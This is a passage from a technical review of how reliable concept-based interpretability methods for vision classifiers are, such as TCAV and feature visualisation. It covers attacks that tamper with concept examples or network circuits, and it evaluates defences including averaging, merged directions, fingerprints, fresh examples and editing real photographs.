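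Some methods rely less on people's interpretation of examples. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) needs no concept examples. It removes one patch of an image at a time to find cues that a prediction depends on, such as watermarks. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches automatically for features that influence a class but rarely occur with it in less biased images. It identified shortcuts for freight cars and hummingbirds, although its results depend on which images count as less biased.

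### How likely is tampering?

Most outsiders could not carry out the attack because they cannot change the concept examples. It would be easier for the maintainer of a public image collection, or for a developer who supplies the examples for an audit of its own model.

An attacker gains more by altering concept examples that people reuse, because the changes affect every analysis that uses them. Altering one photograph that a classifier is about to process changes only the explanation for that photograph. Shared examples could also make the errors look like independent confirmation. If ten teams download the same altered images of stripes and all find that stripes don't matter for recognising zebras, their agreement adds little to the first result.

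But a developer with something to hide has more direct options. Geirhos and colleagues showed that whoever controls a network can change its visualisations almost at will. They added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. When the input is a photograph, a feather unit responds to feathers as before. During feature visualisation, the circuit passes on the signal from a different unit, so the resulting image shows a doughnut. Applying this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

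An auditor can defeat an attack on concept examples by collecting fresh ones, but fresh examples would not remove a circuit built into the model to mislead feature visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against feature visualisation as a tool for outside auditors, such as regulators, who did not train the model. They also say that such tampering may rarely be plausible in practice.

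The most realistic attacker is probably someone who can alter the example images in a shared collection but can't change the network. They would have little control over who used the images, and the attack transfers only moderately well between networks. There is no public record of anyone doing this.

Noise, compression and mismatched image sources are common in ordinary collections, though their typical effect is unknown. At least until someone reports a real attack, a user has more reason to worry about this accidental damage than about an attacker, who would need both access and a motive.

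### Forming hypotheses and confirming them

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion about it. They also advise combining the visualisations with other methods, including real images from a dataset, though they note that someone could manipulate those too.

The 2022 user study seems at first to contradict this advice. TCAV helped people reject a faulty model only when they already knew about the possible signals, which sounds like confirmation. Adebayo and colleagues also advise choosing the suspected concept in advance and testing it against the class it may affect.

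Most of the conflict is resolved by distinguishing between looking for a named cue and proving that the network relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues show that people do better when they have a particular cue in mind, but not that a high score is enough proof of reliance. In the tests by Nicolson and colleagues, for example, red scored highly for a class that the network recognised well without it. TCAV also cannot reveal a cue that the user never thought of, so it suits only part of the exploration. The audit of the ox class is a better example to follow, because it used inspection of units to form the suspicion about palm trees and new pictures to test it.

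A rough calculation shows why a suspicious picture is more informative than a reassuring one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a shortcut, and that users recognise a shortcut 42% of the time, the rate for the best single method in a test with planted trojans. Suppose also that they wrongly suspect 10% of the sound models. The 10% is an assumption, because every network in that test was faulty.

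| | Faulty models | Sound models | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suspects a shortcut | 84 | 80 | 51% |
| User sees nothing wrong | 116 | 720 | 14% |

A suspicion raises the probability that a model is faulty from 20% to 51%, which justifies further tests but not withdrawing the model. Finding nothing suspicious lowers the probability only to 14%, and most of the faulty models are among those that raised no suspicion.

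The advice therefore protects people better against rejecting a sound model than against accepting a faulty one. If altered examples make blue sky look important to the stop-sign classifier, a careful user can replace the sky in some photographs and see that the predictions stay the same. But if altered examples hide a real dependence on the sky, the explanation gives the user no reason to run that test.

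## Which checks catch or reduce the problem?

No published check reliably detects altered concept examples, and several obvious ones miss them. Methods that make concept directions more stable mostly reduce chance variation, not a flaw that all the examples share. Researchers appear to have tested only one defence against the token pushing attack, which reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Collecting fresh examples and editing real photographs look more promising, but nobody seems to have tried either against the attack.

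### Repeating TCAV with new random images

Brown and Kvinge used 70 sets of random images to make sure that the result did not depend on having the right contrast images, but the altered examples were present in every run. With the difference-of-means method, run $j$ gives the direction

$$v_j = (\mu_C + \bar{\Delta}) - r_j,$$

where $\mu_C$ is the average activation of the clean examples, $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average shift that the attacker caused, and $r_j$ is the average for the $j$-th set of random images. Averaging over many runs smooths out $r_j$ but leaves $\bar{\Delta}$ untouched. More runs also narrow the margin of error, so the false score looks more certain.

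The spread between runs may still help detect altered examples. For stripes and zebras in layer mixed3b, the margin of error was 0.01 with clean examples and 0.02 with noisy ones, but 0.09 to 0.11 after the attacks aimed at individual layers. This roughly fits the two-channel example, in which changing the random images turns a short leftover direction much more than a long one. But the attack aimed at the final class scores lowered the score for stripes and zebras about as much, with a margin of only 0.03. A targeted attack can also leave a long direction, so its runs might agree well. A wide spread is therefore a reason to look more closely at the examples, but a narrow spread is only weak evidence that they are unaltered.

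### Looking at the direction, the images or the accuracy

Kim and colleagues suggested checking a concept direction by turning it into a picture with DeepDream. Brown and Kvinge tried this on directions for stripes, honeycombs and scales, using the image whose activations had the highest cosine similarity with each direction. After an attack aimed at layer mixed4d, the pictures for mixed3b and mixed4b still resembled the original concepts, apart from unnatural colours. In the TCAV experiment, an attack aimed at the same layer had lowered the zebra score for stripes from 0.90 to 0.30 in mixed3b and from 0.68 to 0.18 in mixed4b. A user could therefore see a convincing picture of stripes even when the score was badly wrong.

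One possible reason is that cosine similarity ignores length, so an attack that only shortened the direction would lower the magnitude score without changing the picture. The direction may also still contain some stripes among many small components that no single image can match, in which case the optimiser would mostly draw stripes. The odd colours might warn only someone with a clean picture for comparison, because synthetic images often have odd colours.

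People are also unlikely to spot the changes in the example images, since even stronger random noise left the probing images of Srivastava and colleagues looking unchanged. Recognising altered images is harder than including them in a sample. In the attack that changed a label from "bus" to "bed", 4% of the images were altered, so a random sample of 100 would contain about four. Inspection can still catch visible flaws, such as a watermark or the same background in every picture.

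Checking the network's accuracy is not much better at detecting altered images. Srivastava and colleagues tested MILAN with probing images from the validation set of Places365, a collection of scene photographs with known classes, so a user could check whether the network still classified them correctly. Even the largest perturbation lowered the accuracy by less than 2%. This is partly because altering 800 of 36,500 images cannot lower accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, even if the network misclassifies all 800. For concept examples, this check is often impossible, because concepts such as "striped" are not among the classes that an ImageNet network can predict.

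### Averaging and larger random sets

The choice of random images can greatly change a concept direction, even without tampering. *Adversarial TCAV* (Soni, Shah and colleagues, 2020) fitted directions for sharks' fins, cats' tails and cats' fur in three networks, using 50 random seeds (starting values that determine the random choices). It then ranked test images with each direction and measured recall, the share of known concept images that the ranking retrieved. For tails in VGG16, recall ranged from 18% to 86% depending on the seed.

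Their remedy has two steps. They first change every concept and contrast image slightly:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x h_k(x)\big),$$

where $h_k$ is the network's score for the class it already predicts. This should move the two groups of images further apart. They then fit ten linear classifiers with different random examples and average the resulting directions. The table gives the mean recall in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

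| Network and concept | Ordinary TCAV | With the remedy | Ordinary standard deviation divided by √10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fins | 18 (11.1) | 77 (3.4) | 3.5 |
| VGG16, tails | 52 (20.9) | 81 (6.4) | 6.6 |
| ResNet18, fins | 44 (19.3) | 62 (6.0) | 6.1 |
| ResNet18, tails | 67 (14.8) | 77 (4.2) | 4.7 |
| AlexNet, fins | 37 (22.2) | 65 (11.0) | 7.0 |
| AlexNet, tails | 42 (14.6) | 60 (5.2) | 4.6 |

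(The table leaves out fur because the published figures for VGG16 and AlexNet are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.)

Averaging ten independent results divides their standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2. The last column gives the standard deviation expected from averaging alone, which is close to the observed figure in every row but one. Averaging may therefore explain most of the reduction in variation, if the ordinary method used one classifier per seed and recall changes roughly in proportion to errors in the direction. The main effect of changing the images would then be to raise recall.

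The word "adversarial" in the title refers to the remedy. Soni and colleagues tested the remedy against an attack that altered the test images, not the concept examples. If an attacker had already altered the examples, the remedy would add a second calculated pattern without removing the first.

A larger set of random images also makes the direction steadier. Wenkmann and Garreau prove this for a fixed set of concept examples. As the number of random images $N$ grows, the fitted direction $v_N$ approaches a limit $v_\infty$, and

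$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty)$$

approaches a bell curve of fixed width. This explains the inverse relationship between the variance and the number of random images, which also held in their experiments with tables, text and models that combine images with text.

But the limit depends on the concept examples, so adding random images cannot make up for altered concept examples. Using only 40 concept examples also causes chance variation that more random images cannot remove. In the two-channel example, raising the number of random images from 50 to 5,000 lowers the standard deviation only from 0.21 to 0.16, according to the formula Schnoor and colleagues derived for the difference-of-means method.

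There is some disagreement about how to use a limited supply of random images. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend putting them all into one difference-of-means direction when the direction itself matters, as it does in faceted feature visualisation. For TCAV scores, they recommend splitting the images across several runs and averaging, because scores near neutral can flip however precise the direction is. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues argue that splitting may be unnecessary if the score no longer depends only on signs. They replace each yes-or-no vote with

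$$\Phi(\alpha S),$$

where $S$ is the sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. With $\alpha = 1$, sensitivities of 0.001 and −0.001 give votes of 0.5004 and 0.4996 instead of 1 and 0. One choice of $\alpha$ turns the vote into a calibrated probability that the true sensitivity is positive. This would be a real improvement for borderline concepts, but the calibration assumes that the examples represent the concept.

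### Directions that ignore distracting signals

A linear classifier can give a misleading direction because its weights show how best to separate two groups, not how the groups differ. Suppose that striped examples have 4 more units of stripes than the contrast images and the same amount of dots. Within each group, the two activations tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because both respond to contrast, with variances of 2 and a covariance of 1. For groups with bell-shaped distributions, the best linear classifier has the weights

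$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8/3 \\ -4/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It subtracts dots to cancel the fluctuation that both channels share. This separates the groups well but turns the direction by 27 degrees, so a faceted visualisation would suppress dots for no good reason.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a pattern-based direction, which describes how the activations change with the label rather than how to predict the label from the activations. When each image either shows the concept or doesn't, this direction is the average activation of the images that show it minus the average of those that don't, which is $(4, 0)$ in this example.

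This was tested on pairs of images with and without a concept, because comparing their activations gives the concept's true direction. The changes were timestamps added to photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands and altered body parts on computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern-based directions were closer to the true ones than those from ordinary classifiers, although the classifiers were better at telling the images apart.

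Pahde and colleagues tested the method's resistance to distracting signals but not to altered examples, and the algebra suggests it is unlikely to resist those. The same method produced the 76-degree turn in the earlier two-channel example. Replacing the average with a median might help if an attacker altered fewer than half of the examples, but Brown and Kvinge altered all of them.

### The one defence tested against the attack

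He et al. combine a concept's directions from all layers into one. Small networks called autoencoders first compress each layer's direction to a common size. A second network learns to place the directions for the same concept close together, and a third merges them. Finally, the autoencoders convert the merged direction back into one for each layer. Training penalises differences in TCAV scores between layers.

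The test used the targeted attack on layer mixed5a of GoogLeNet that makes dots look important for zebras. The table gives the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity to dots.

| | Ordinary TCAV, clean | Ordinary TCAV, attacked | Merged, clean | Merged, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer mixed5a | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Average over layers | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

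After the attack, the merged scores are close to the neutral value of 0.5, so a user would probably not conclude that dots matter. However, this result covers only one concept, one class and one attacked layer, and the attack was designed without the defence in mind. He and colleagues argue that merging limits the harm from an attack on a single layer, but Brown and Kvinge found that changes aimed at one layer also lowered the scores in others. An attacker who expected the defence could also target several layers at once.

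Agreement between layers also does not guarantee that a score is correct. In MobileNetV2, zigzags still scored slightly higher than stripes for zebras after merging (0.63 against 0.60), and this doubtful ranking looked more reliable because the scores now varied much less from layer to layer.

Other recent defences are for concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts and then use them to choose a class. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a defence that smooths the concept values, and *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) studies changes to training that make these models harder to fool. These defences protect a model's own concept predictions, not example images used to study an existing network.

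### Fingerprints and fresh examples

The remaining checks are inferences from the evidence, and no study appears to have tested them against altered concept examples.

The simplest check is to publish a fingerprint of each concept set. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing even one pixel value gives a completely different string. A user who computes the same string as the publisher can be confident that nobody has changed the images since publication. The publisher should store the fingerprint separately from the images, or an attacker could replace both. A fingerprint changes even when someone harmlessly resaves a file, and it cannot reveal changes made before publication. Version numbers help with those earlier changes, because researchers can find every analysis that used a set later found to be flawed.

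The record should also cover the network and the contrast images, since altering those images can change the direction too. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) describes an attack that adjusts a network's weights until the images that used to activate a channel most strongly hardly activate it. A fingerprint of the network would reveal this if an outsider had changed it after publication, but not if the developer had changed it before release.

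Independently collected images can expose changes made to the examples before publication. A user could repeat the visualisations with such images and see whether the difference exceeds normal variation, which was 0.26 between Brown and Kvinge's clean runs. That figure is not a universal threshold, because it depends on the network, the channels and the version of the distance, and it may be too strict for images from different sources. A fairer test would split each collection in half and compare the differences within collections with the difference between them. If only the difference between collections is large, a third collection may help to show which one is unusual. Noise alone produced distances above 1.1, so a large difference does not prove that anyone tampered with the images.

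A cheaper test is whether the fitted direction recognises fresh photographs. In the two-channel example, suppose that each activation varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that a direction $v$ ranks a fresh concept image above a contrast image is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{v \cdot (m_C - m_R)}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert v \rVert}\right),$$

where $m_C$ and $m_R$ are the average activations of the two kinds of image.

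| Direction fitted to | Fresh striped images ranked higher | Fresh dotted images ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Clean striped examples, $(4, 0)$ | 99.8% | 50% |
| Untargeted attack, $(0.1, 0.4)$ | 75% | 99.7% |
| Targeted attack, $(0.5, 3)$ | 68% | 99.7% |

A "striped" direction that recognises dots better than stripes is clearly wrong. Real networks have far more channels, so the results would be less clear-cut. Testing on more images from the same altered collection would not work, because the classifier might be recognising the attacker's changes.

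### Adding noise on purpose

Adding increasing amounts of noise to the examples shows how much ordinary damage an explanation can withstand. Repeating the test with noise in the contrast images too would help show whether the classifier is mainly detecting the noise.

The same approach works for neuron labels. Srivastava and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 60% of the probing images. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, this changed 11% of Network Dissection's labels and 25% of MILAN's. A user could mark the changed labels as fragile and rely more on the rest.

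A set of examples can pass a noise test and still be vulnerable to an attacker. In layers mixed4a and mixed4b, noise hardly changed the TCAV score for stripes, but attacks aimed at those layers lowered it by more than a third. Examples that an attacker has already altered might also pass the test, because a false label can have a higher overlap score than the true label had.

### Editing real photographs

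The most direct check on a finding is to change the suspected cue in real photographs and measure the effect on the network's output. This test uses no concept direction, so altered concept examples cannot affect its result. If a TCAV score indicates that corgis matter for the honeycomb class, a user can paste corgis into varied photographs and see whether the honeycomb score rises.

Pahde and colleagues used this kind of test to measure how much a model relied on known shortcuts. They trained a ResNet18 on skin photographs in which some of the melanoma images carried a timestamp. Adding a timestamp to every test image lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 54%. A separate test used sticking plasters, which occur naturally in the collection. Pasting one into every image lowered accuracy only from 84% to 79%.

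An edit can also mislead, because a pasted plaster may cover part of a mole or leave an unnatural edge, and either could lower the accuracy. Pasting a plain patch of the same size and shape in the same place would help separate these effects from the effect of the plaster itself.

To catch cues that altered examples have hidden, a user can list plausible shortcuts before looking at any concept scores, then test all of them, even those that score near zero. For the stop-sign classifier, the list might include the sky, the pole and the roadside. This check would still miss a shortcut that nobody had thought of.
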